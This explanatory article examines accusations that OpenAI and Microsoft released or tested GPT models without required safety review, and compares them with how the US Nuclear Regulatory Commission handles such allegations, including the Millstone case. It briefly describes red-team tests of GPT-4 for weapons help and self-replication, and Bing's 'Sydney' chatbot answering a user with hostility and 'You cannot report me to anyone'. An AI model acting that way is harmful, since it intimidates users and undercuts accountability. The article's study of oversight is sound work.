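# Claims that OpenAI skipped safety steps, and why no authority could rule on them

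## Background: how OpenAI released models and who accused it of what

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that makes the GPT language models and ChatGPT, which runs on them. Between 2023 and 2025, several former directors and a number of current and former employees accused it of putting products ahead of safety. Their more specific claims were that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft had released a model before the required safety review, that OpenAI had rushed the tests of another model, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had misinformed the people responsible for overseeing him, and that the company had kept staff from speaking about such things. OpenAI disputed much of this. Witnesses gave sworn evidence on the matter at only one trial, in 2026, which ended without a ruling on it.

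### A charity's board over a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to fund larger-scale research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has governed and controlled the subsidiary ever since.

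The subsidiary capped what investors could earn, which companies rarely do in advance, as Fortune (2023) noted. Investors also signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the business and that the business would serve the nonprofit's charitable purposes, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article from a Columbia Law School blog. Microsoft, which invested billions of dollars, held a minority stake in a subsidiary one level further down. It had no vote on the nonprofit's board in 2022 or 2023.

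The directors of a charity could formally overrule the managers and dismiss the chief executive without Microsoft's approval. They dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving.

The board's outside directors did not work at OpenAI, and much of what they knew about the company came from Altman. Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, called the chief executive "your main source of information about the company" in a podcast interview covered by Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter, and she repeated this under oath in 2026, the Daily Journal reported. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018 according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), testified that directors had little confidence in the information they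 received, as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and distributed its models, and its role as a distributor matters more to the claims about skipped reviews. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement for the British government's AI safety summit that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore build a GPT model into its own products, such as the Bing search engine. Because either company could release a model to the public, a review that bound only OpenAI would not have covered Microsoft's releases.

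OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, creating a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. When the change took effect, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new corporation, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation still appoints every director. All the accusations concern the years before this change, so the older arrangement applies to them.

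### What a review before release is for

Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text rather than programming its abilities by hand, so they find out what it can do by testing it. A safety review before release lets them look for dangerous abilities while they can still fix the model or hold it back.

For GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts, called "red-teamers", try to get harmful help from the model. They found that it shortened the time someone would need for research on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in some cases by several hours, but that access to it was not enough by itself to let anyone acquire a weapon. It could explain some software flaws but did poorly at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective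 at it. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 further to refuse malicious hacking requests. A correction like this protects the first users only if it is made before release.

Building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", Toner said in testimony that Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge. No agreed test shows that a model is safe, so whether a company completed its review does not establish whether the model it released is harmful. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had released before its review. She said the model posed no huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful."

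In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, which made the final check before deployment. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model above that level, so the disputes about the board concern the first use of its approval procedure.

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for severe risks, which it revised in April 2025. The company committed to deploying its latest technology only if it judged the technology safe in areas such as cybersecurity and nuclear threats, Reuters reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and sends recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his leadership team decide whether to release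 a model, and the board can reverse their decision, according to The Edge Singapore. Since May 2024 the board has also had a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major releases and can delay them.

The public sees little of OpenAI's release process. With a major new model, OpenAI usually publishes a system card, a report it writes itself on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Everyone with formal power to stop a release worked for OpenAI or Microsoft or sat on OpenAI's board.

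### The accusations in order

The accusations came out a few at a time, often long after the events and often from people who had left OpenAI. The first two entries are dated by when the events happened, but the book excerpt behind them appeared only in 2025.

- December 2022: Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.
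- Around the same time: Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to Hagey's account.
- November 2023: The directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no detail.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and accused the company of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products", in the words that Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, quotes.
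- May 2024: Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which they promised not to criticise the company, or risk losing their equity.
- May 2024: Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's self-governance had failed. Toner told a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board "inaccurate information" about safety processes, as Fortune (2024) reported.
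- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which asked AI companies to let staff voice safety concerns in public.
- July 2024: OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it had released that May, into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners.
- July 2024: Whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's agreements with its staff.
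- April 2025: People who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now got days where they had once had months. OpenAI credited more efficient, partly automated testing.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to the strength of the case. In June 2025 two watchdog groups gathered many of them into a long report, *The OpenAI Files*, and Nolan pointed out that much of it had already appeared in the press. Several complaints also trace back to the same few people and months.

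The sworn testimony from 2026 is better evidence, because witnesses risked perjury if they lied. It came from a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He had left OpenAI and started a rival, xAI. Toner, McCauley, Campbell and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, all testified. Some witnesses had interests of their own, and Murati now runs a competing company. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That makes it harder to attribute her testimony to a grudge. The judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC News reported, and the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026).

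OpenAI's fullest reply to its former directors came in May 2024 from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's dismissal. They wrote in The Economist that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. That answers people who thought he had to go, but it doesn't settle whether anyone skipped a safety review, because a board may have good reason to keep a chief executive even if someone skipped one under him.

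### What it takes to decide such a claim

To adjudicate a claim is to decide it in a way that binds both sides. This requires a written standard that was in force at the time of the conduct, access to the facts, usually through records and witnesses who are free to talk, and a decision-maker who has the authority to rule and is independent of the accused. The decision-maker must also be able to order a remedy that corrects the conduct or protects the person who reported it.

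Suppose a cook tells the city that the restaurant where she works serves chicken without checking that it is cooked through. The health code sets a minimum temperature, and a city inspector can enter the kitchen, check the chicken's temperature, read the log, and fine the owner or close the restaurant. Without the code, the cook and the owner could only argue about what careful cooking means. If the inspector couldn't enter the kitchen, it would be her word against his. If the inspector were the owner's brother, no one outside the family would have to believe the result. If the inspector couldn't fine the owner or close the restaurant, the owner could ignore the finding.

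Some bodies do useful work without the power to impose a remedy, so it is debatable whether an authority needs that power. The US National Transportation Safety Board establishes why aircraft crash and cannot punish anybody. But its findings carry weight partly because another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can turn them into orders. Where no such agency exists, a finding of fact may still inform the public, but the company can ignore it.

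### Omitted, rushed or misreported

How hard a claim is to decide depends on exactly what the accuser says happened, and retellings of the OpenAI story often leave that unclear.

The simplest kind of claim is that a company omitted a step. Checking it requires finding out whether a rule required the step and whether the company took it before release. The complaint about Microsoft's test in India is a claim of this kind, and a dated record of approval, or proof that none existed, would largely settle it.

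People who complained about GPT-4o accused OpenAI of rushing its safety tests, and so conceded that it had run them. A decision-maker could uphold such a complaint only with a standard for how long or how thorough the tests had to be. A week of tests may satisfy a rule that merely calls for tests. Without such a standard, the question becomes whether the tests were good enough, and competent testers can honestly disagree about that.

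A claim of misreporting concerns what someone said about a safety step, whether it was true, and whether the speaker knew. Such a claim can succeed even if nobody skipped the step. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model need not go before the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with another executive, Jason Kwon, and made sure the model went through the board, so on her account Altman's statement was false but the review was not skipped. Similarly, if Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved one, he misinformed them, but that alone would not show that the other two reached users without approval.

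Some of the best-known accusations fit none of these descriptions. Leike's remark about shiny products is a judgment about priorities, and no tribunal could uphold it without a rule on how much weight a company must give to safety. The complaints about non-disparagement agreements concern access to the facts, not testing. OpenAI's own staff were best placed to know whether it had taken a safety step, and some of them had promised on leaving not to criticise the company.

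## How a nuclear regulator decides a claim that a safety step was skipped

An engineer at a US nuclear plant who believes her employer skipped a safety step can take the claim to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The NRC has everything it needs to rule on the claim: binding rules, access to the plants, independence from the companies and the power to fine them. It also follows a written procedure for such claims, but it still took years to act in one well-known case, at the Millstone plant in Connecticut.

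### From a report to a review board

The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), an internal directive, defines an allegation broadly as any assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the NRC regulates, if nobody has yet established whether the assertion is true. The person making it needs no proof and can stay anonymous. She does not have to contact the NRC, because its staff can open a file on a claim they find in a newspaper, on television or on social media. If Helen Toner's podcast remarks about safety processes had concerned a reactor, an NRC employee who heard them could have opened a file.

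Some complaints fall outside this process. If a company has already logged a problem in its own system for correcting faults, the NRC leaves it there unless someone can explain why the company is mishandling it. Complaints about NRC staff go to the agency's inspector general, who investigates internal misconduct.

An employee of the regulator who receives an allegation should pass it on within five days to a coordinator, who numbers it and tracks it until the case closes. Staff accept nothing off the record. They try to keep the name of the person who made the allegation from her employer, but they must tell her when they might have to reveal it, for instance under a court order or to pursue an investigation. The regulator normally sends her a letter within 30 days restating her concerns, so she can correct any misunderstanding early.

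An allegation review board should normally hold its first meeting within the same 30 days. It has at least three members: a senior manager as chair, the coordinator, and another responsible person from the office handling the case. If the claim involves deliberate wrongdoing, an investigator and a lawyer should also attend. At this meeting, the board judges how much the matter could affect safety, chooses a way to check it, and assigns the work with expected completion dates. It doesn't decide at this stage whether the claim is true. Staff can act before the board meets if the danger is immediate. A technical question still open after six months goes back to the board, then again about every four months.

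### Asking the company, inspecting or investigating

The board can ask the company for information, send technical staff to inspect, call in investigators, or combine these.

Under the directive, NRC staff should ask the company about the claim whenever that is "possible and appropriate", because the company is responsible for the plant's safety and has the people, equipment and documents. The company must review the matter and report in writing, describing how independent its reviewers were and justifying the number of people they interviewed. NRC staff then check part of the answer, for example by reading the documents it cites or inspecting the plant. If the company did a poor job, they can demand another review or investigate themselves.

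This lets the accused company investigate itself. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the NRC's policy at the time of referring "as many allegations as possible to the licensee" (the company that holds the licence), and wanted it to refer as few as possible. Under the 2024 directive, staff generally don't ask the company if doing so would reveal who made the claim or compromise an investigation, or if the claim accuses senior managers and an independent answer is therefore unlikely. Several of the claims about OpenAI concern what Sam Altman told directors and colleagues, so by the NRC's test, OpenAI's management would have been the wrong body to check them.

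Investigators handle suspected wrongdoing, which the NRC defines as breaking a rule deliberately or through careless disregard. They collect testimony, documents and physical evidence. At the board's first meeting or soon after, staff should draft the notice of violation that the company would receive if the claim were true. This requires them to identify the relevant rule before anyone spends months investigating the facts. If preliminary work shows that the alleged conduct would not have broken any rule, the investigators can close their case.

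The NRC can pursue some complaints that no regulation covers. If workers report that colleagues are afraid to raise safety problems, the NRC treats this as an allegation because frightened workers may keep quiet about a fault. Without a regulation, it cannot issue a notice of violation, but it can inspect, survey the staff or write to the company. It upheld complaints of this kind from 2024 about the operations department at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida.

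### How cases end

The NRC cannot close a case until it has reached a conclusion on each concern or decided that it lacks the information to reach one. It then writes to the person who raised the concerns, if it knows who she is, and sets out the facts, its evaluation and its conclusions. If she has the facts right but they don't amount to a safety problem or a broken rule, the staff must acknowledge what she got right and explain why they did not uphold the concern. If she objects to the answer, the board has to meet again.

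The public learns much less. Inspectors write up a problem without revealing that anyone reported it, because this could expose the person who did. The NRC can publish its assessment of an allegation that someone has made very publicly, but it rarely does.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. They covered reactors, other users of nuclear material, and suppliers. In 2024, the NRC substantiated 18% of the concerns about reactors and 39% of those about nuclear materials, some of which were still open. The five-year averages were about 22% for reactors and 47% for materials.

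Only about one reactor concern in five is substantiated, so an uninvestigated complaint shouldn't be treated as proved, whether it concerns a reactor or a language model. It shouldn't be dismissed either, because the NRC could identify the sound complaints only by checking them. An unsubstantiated concern may also be true but lack enough evidence. Companies themselves, rather than disgruntled workers, reported 48% of the suspected wrongdoing in 2024.

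The NRC responds to violations mainly with notices of violation and fines. It took 71 "escalated" enforcement actions against companies and individuals in 2025, and 73 in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Inspectors also find violations without an allegation, so these figures don't show how often allegations lead to penalties. If investigators substantiate deliberate wrongdoing, they also inform the Justice Department, which can consider criminal charges.

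In 2026 the NRC abolished its separate Office of Enforcement and put allegations, enforcement and investigations under a new office led by a chief nuclear reactor inspector. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) attributes the change to a shift of attention and resources towards licensing. The NRC conceded that it would lose some efficiency but expected strong oversight to keep enforcement consistent.

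### Millstone: fuel moved too soon

After operators shut down a reactor to refuel it, the fuel keeps giving off heat, though less with every hour. At Millstone 1, the oldest of the plant's three reactors, workers moved the fuel into a pool of water, where a cooling system had to carry the heat away. The longer they waited before moving the fuel, the less heat the system had to remove.

The plant's safety analysis report, one of the documents behind its licence, assumed that workers would wait 150 hours after shutdown to move part of the fuel, or 250 hours to move all of it. The pool's own cooling system could handle the partial load, but for a full load it needed help from a second system, which normally cooled the reactor after shutdown.

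In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, petitioned the NRC with a citizens' group called We the People. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had obtained changes to the licence through false statements, according to *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, a paper by the head of the NRC's staff (Taylor, 1996).

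The NRC eventually confirmed the central part of the claim about timing. Its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) found that on ten occasions between 1974 and 1991 the company began unloading the full core less than 250 hours after shutdown, and that on seven of those it waited less than 150 hours. On one further occasion it moved part of the core before 150 hours had passed. The NRC did not give the exact number of hours for each shutdown.

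A federal rule allowed the company to depart from its safety report by moving fuel early, without asking the NRC, provided that the change raised no safety question the NRC had yet to review. But the company had to put its reasons in a written evaluation, and it had not done so. The skipped step at Millstone was therefore an analysis, so the case is fairly similar to a claim that a company released an AI model without its required review.

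The NRC upheld the claim even though the pool never exceeded its temperature limit. During most of the shutdowns, the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's own equipment was designed to remove. Operators used the second cooling system to remove the rest, and between 1980 and 1991 they ran the two systems together without a written procedure.

The NRC did not blame the company on a related point. The company's safety report used the words "abnormal" and "emergency" for unloading the full core, yet the company did this during most refuellings. The NRC concluded that the words were not a specific commitment about frequency, though they could be read as a promise to do it rarely. It also noted that it had itself encouraged full unloading to reduce risk during shutdowns. The NRC could enforce the waiting times because the report gave them as numbers, but it could not enforce a limit that was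 only implied by the word "abnormal" or "emergency".

### What the NRC knew, and when

At a meeting in June 1988, the company told NRC staff that it unloaded the full core at Millstone 1. Eight days later it applied to store more fuel in the pool. The application described waits of 150 and 250 hours but did not mention that the company routinely started sooner. The NRC later cited the omission as a separate violation, because companies must give it complete and accurate information.

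Someone raised the timing problem in June 1992, and in October 1993 the company reported to the NRC that the pool's cooling system might have been inadequate. The company described a hypothetical case in which workers began a full unloading after 150 hours, but did not give the dates of the seven or more shutdowns when they had begun even earlier. In April 1994 the NRC recorded a violation without formally citing the company for it. The agency wrote in 1999 that it would have taken stronger action if it had known how often workers had started early and how little regard the company had shown for the rules.

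NRC investigators began work in May 1994. While their work continued and Galatis's petition was pending, the company was seeking a licence change that would make full unloading a normal part of refuelling. The petitioners wanted the NRC to refuse. At a public meeting near the plant on 8 November 1995, NRC staff would not discuss the company's past conduct because of the investigations. They approved the change the next day, having checked the cooling analysis themselves, inspected the new equipment and procedures, and found the proposal acceptable. The approval settled whether the company could unload fuel safely in future, but left open whether it had broken the rules in the past.

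The NRC tolerated the practice for years, even though it had a binding rule and the power to enforce it. The company's incomplete reports explain only part of the delay. The agency had the required waiting times in its files and knew from 1988 that Millstone 1 unloaded full cores, so it could have asked when each transfer began. By late 1993 it knew that the timing was in doubt, and it first responded by finding a violation without issuing a citation. In December 1995 the NRC Office of the Inspector General issued a report titled "NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate - Millstone Unit 1".

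The case moved slowly even after the petition. In January 1996 Taylor expected a final decision on the petition that July. The NRC issued a formal notice of violation in May 1999, nearly four years after Galatis and We the People filed their petition. The notice listed four violations, which the NRC attributed to careless disregard of its requirements, and imposed no fine.

Too much time had passed for the NRC to fine the company for three of the violations, and the company had waived the time limit for the fourth. The NRC said it would not have imposed a fine anyway. In December 1997 it had fined the company $2.1 million for other violations at Millstone, which it traced to the same "deficient safety culture". The company had also kept all three reactors shut for about two years and replaced nearly all of its management, and Millstone 1 had closed permanently. The $2.1 million therefore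 fairly reflects what the company paid in fines for the wider failures at Millstone, but it was not a fine for moving fuel too soon.

The NRC also surveyed fuel pools across the industry and found discrepancies in fuel unloading at other plants, though it considered Millstone's problems broader and more serious.

### Safety claims and retaliation claims

A worker who reports a skipped step may lose her job for it. American law treats her dismissal as a separate question from whether she was right about the step, and an agency other than the nuclear regulator can compensate her.

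In the nuclear industry, a worker who believes her employer punished her for raising a safety concern has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department agrees, it can order the employer to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also investigate the retaliation and take action against the employer, but leaves her personal remedy to the Labor Department. The NRC examines the original safety concern whatever the Labor Department does. A worker can therefore lose her retaliation case, perhaps because her employer had a legitimate reason to dismiss her, and still get an answer from the NRC about her safety concern.

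The NRC first offers mediation to workers whose retaliation claims look plausible. If the two sides settle, NRC lawyers check that the agreement doesn't restrict the worker from reporting safety concerns. NRC rules prohibit such restrictions, so a nuclear company could not lawfully use a non-disparagement agreement to stop a former engineer from going to the regulator.

These protections don't produce quick results. According to the NRC, retaliation was the largest category of reactor concerns in 2024, apart from wrongdoing of all kinds. By the end of April 2025, the agency had not upheld any of the 2024 retaliation claims, although most of those that warranted an investigation were still open.

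Aviation has a similar arrangement under AIR21, a federal law passed in 2000. An airline mechanic who says her employer fired her for reporting a skipped inspection complains to the Labor Department, which notifies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA examines whether the airline broke a safety rule and can penalise it, while the Labor Department examines whether the airline retaliated and can order it to reinstate the mechanic with back pay.

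### The questions an adjudicator must answer

Anyone ruling on the claims about OpenAI would need answers to much the same questions that the NRC faced at Millstone:

- What exactly did the company omit, rush or misreport, and when?
- Which dated records and witnesses can show what happened, and can the adjudicator reach them without relying on the accused?
- Are the people who know the facts free to talk?
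- Which written rule applied on that date, and did it require the step or merely describe it?
- Who has the authority to rule, and is that body independent of the accused?
- What can it order the company to do, and is there still time to order it?
- If the company punished the person who reported the problem, who can put that right?

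## Establishing the facts: releases without the safety board's approval

At Millstone, the NRC could compare the hours workers waited after each shutdown with the hours in the plant's safety report. The equivalent check for GPT-4 would compare a dated list of the Deployment Safety Board's approvals with the dates when people outside OpenAI and Microsoft first used the model. Public accounts of the board's early work instead rely mostly on people's memories, along with a few company statements and some testimony from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.

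Three claims concern the board:

- Altman told OpenAI's directors that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- Altman told Mira Murati that the company's lawyers had exempted a new model from review.

Only in the case of the India test did a witness describe a model reaching users before the board had reviewed it.

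### Three enhancements, one approval

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Keach Hagey's account of the enhancements draws on what insiders told her. Helen Toner, who is central to the account, was a director in December 2022 and could testify first-hand to what Altman told the directors about approvals. She could know what the safety board had decided only from its members or its paperwork.

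Toner's public remarks fit the claim but are less specific. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that Altman had hampered the directors for years by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright, as Fortune (2024) reported. If she was also one of Hagey's sources, the podcast and the book are not independent accounts.

In May 2026 the jury in Musk v. Altman watched a recording of testimony Toner had given under oath before the trial. According to Lopatto's notes, Toner said she wasn't surprised that no one told her about ChatGPT's launch, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She took this as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee him. The three enhancements don't appear in the notes, so the claim about them still rests mainly on journalists' sources.

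Even if Altman's statement was false, he may have believed it. Someone could have misinformed him, or he could have mistaken a favourable discussion for approval. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests they were fairly loose at the start. Loose procedures are easier to misunderstand. But Altman was giving this assurance to the people whose job was to oversee him, about enhancements he called somewhat controversial, and he could have checked first.

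Altman has answered the accusations of dishonesty in general terms. On 12 May 2026 he told the jury that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His denial under oath deserves weight, but it doesn't explain where the figure of three came from.

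An investigator who had records of the safety board's approvals and the minutes of the directors' meeting could probably establish in a day whether Altman's statement was false. Finding out whether he knew it was false would take longer, and the best evidence would be his messages from the weeks before the meeting.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India well before GPT-4 existed. This came out in February 2023, after the company's new Bing chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) reports that Microsoft spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston said the name came from an older chat feature, built on "earlier models", that the company had started testing in India in late 2020. Semafor received much the same statement, which added that past lessons had shaped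 Microsoft's approach to responsible AI. Microsoft did not identify in either statement the models it was using in India by the end of 2022.

By then Microsoft had a much stronger model. In its account of how it built the new Bing, Microsoft wrote that OpenAI had shared its next-generation GPT model in the summer of 2022. On 23 November that year, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and had answered a threat to report it with "You cannot report me to anyone." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled what Roose and others saw three months later. At most, the complaint suggests that people in India were using some version of Sydney at the right time, but nobody can tell from the replies which model wrote them.

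In 2023 Microsoft described the safety board in a statement on its AI safety policies, written at the British government's request. It said that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had defined capability levels that would trigger a review of a model "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". It added that several advanced models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. The statement would be literally true even if the board had reviewed GPT-4 only after the test in India, though a reader would naturally conclude that the review came before any member of the public used the model.

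#### The accusation and the denial

The accusation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Kokotajlo had worked in OpenAI's governance division, not at Microsoft, which ran the test. He was also an organiser of the group of insiders behind the Right to Warn letter, according to the newspaper's article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*.

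Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). If this had been true, the accusation would have failed, because there would have been no GPT-4 test for the safety board to approve. His denial also made the public argument about which model Microsoft had used, which only Microsoft and OpenAI could know for certain.

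Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam places the confirmation after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation, published in The New Yorker on 7 April 2026, but gives neither a date nor the company's words. The timing is therefore poorly supported, particularly as Hagey had already described the test as fact in 2025. The confirmation matters more than its date, because Microsoft was admitting something that it had previously denied and that made it look worse. In Madhyamam's account, though, Microsoft confirmed only which model it had used. The evidence that the safety board had not approved the test comes from people at OpenAI.

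It is hard to say whether Shaw's denial was a lie or a mistake. A spokesman depends on what engineers tell him, and the engineers may have known the model by a code name or not thought of an early version as GPT-4. Either way, the false answer stood until someone with inside knowledge, or a journalist with sources, contradicted it. The NRC could cite the company at Millstone for giving it incomplete answers, but a newspaper has no such power.

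#### Who knew about the test

Farrow and Marantz based their article on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft ran the test even though OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley learned of the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

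The summary also includes the claim that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI advised against it, since someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan to do so. Perhaps some staff discussed the plan with Microsoft, and the leaders learned only later that Microsoft had carried it out. Whether the leaders knew matters little for judging Microsoft but a great deal for judging Altman, because he can be faulted for keeping quiet at the meeting only if he already knew.

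Windows Central reported that Altman attended the meeting but did not share the information. It also said that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but it did not specify which ones. The lawyer might have been denying that the test took place, that Altman knew of it, or something else in the account.

Some retellings also overstate the India test's role in Altman's dismissal. TechCrunch called the test one of the red flags that led the directors to act. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

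#### Campbell's evidence on risk and precedent

Rosie Campbell testified in person on 7 May 2026. Among the witness accounts, her reported testimony most directly supports the claim that Microsoft released the model before the safety board had reviewed it. She conceded that the model posed no huge risk, and objected because of the precedent the release set.

Campbell had some reason to be critical of OpenAI. She left after the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She thought the mission would be hard to achieve without that work. But she also volunteered that the model was fairly safe, which a witness trying to do as much damage as possible would be unlikely to do, and this makes the rest of her account more believable.

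In the cross-examination that reporters described, OpenAI's lawyers concentrated on matters unrelated to whether the safety board approved the test in India. They asked Campbell about the company's need for computing power, according to The Mendocino Voice. TechCrunch reported that they also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's company xAI. Both points may have helped OpenAI with the jury.

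Testing a chatbot on a limited group of real users can reasonably be defended as a safety measure, because it exposes faults before everyone has access. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the columnist Roose after his exchange with Sydney that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

Gupta's complaint, if it is genuine, counts against that argument, because a public trial protects later users only if somebody reads the complaints and acts on them. Someone in India described Sydney's hostility three months before Roose did, and Microsoft still launched the new Bing with the same problem. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who found the complaint, said the Microsoft representative who answered it seemed to have no idea what was going on. After the problem reached the front page of The New York Times, Microsoft limited the length of conversations because it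 had decided that very long ones could confuse the model.

A review might not have caught the problem either, and nobody has shown that the test in India did serious harm. Campbell's point about precedent doesn't depend on harm. GPT-4 was the first model that needed the board's approval, and one of the two companies that ran the board had gone ahead without it. If that had no consequences, staff at both companies could reasonably conclude that approval was optional, and the next model might be more dangerous. Whether the test broke the rule depends partly on whether a limited trial counted as a release.

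### What Altman told Murati about the lawyers

The best evidence for any of the three claims concerns a conversation between two executives. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth in saying that the legal department had exempted the new model.

Murati took part in the conversation, so she could give first-hand evidence of what Altman said. Her evidence that it was false depends on Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She asked him about it, and his account did not match Altman's, according to AI Directory. Kwon was well placed to know what the legal department had decided, but Murati's report of what he said is second-hand evidence on that point, and the lawyer questioning her asked only about her understanding. Altman may have spoken to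 a different lawyer, or mistaken a tentative opinion for a decision. To rule those possibilities out, an investigator would need to question Kwon and his staff and see any written advice.

Murati did not name the model in court, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The New Yorker had already published the allegation and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. That identification is plausible, but Murati's testimony can be used to test other claims about GPT-4 Turbo only if she was talking about the same model.

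Retellings have also tended to leave out the end of Murati's account. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, emphasises that Altman falsely claimed to have legal clearance to bypass the safety board, but does not mention that Murati then sent the model to the board. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had released it without review.

Murati called her criticism "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organisation and had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her. The conversation about the lawyers was one example of how he had made her job harder. She also complained more broadly that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", Khaleej Times reported. She replied "Not always" when asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023.

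OpenAI could fairly cite this description in its defence. The executive in charge of the company's technology did not accuse it of releasing a dangerous model, and she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She also thought the directors had handled his dismissal badly, using a process people could not trust.

The distinction between management and safety is less clear than it first appears, however. The board reviewed the model because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and asked someone else. Had she believed him, the model might well have gone out unreviewed, and perhaps no one would have noticed. An airline would treat something like this as a near miss, because nothing but one person's check kept it from going wrong. The weakness would be the same if Altman had honestly misunderstood, since an executive could apparently exempt a model from review by saying that the lawyers had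 agreed.

### A lawyer's premise against a witness's account

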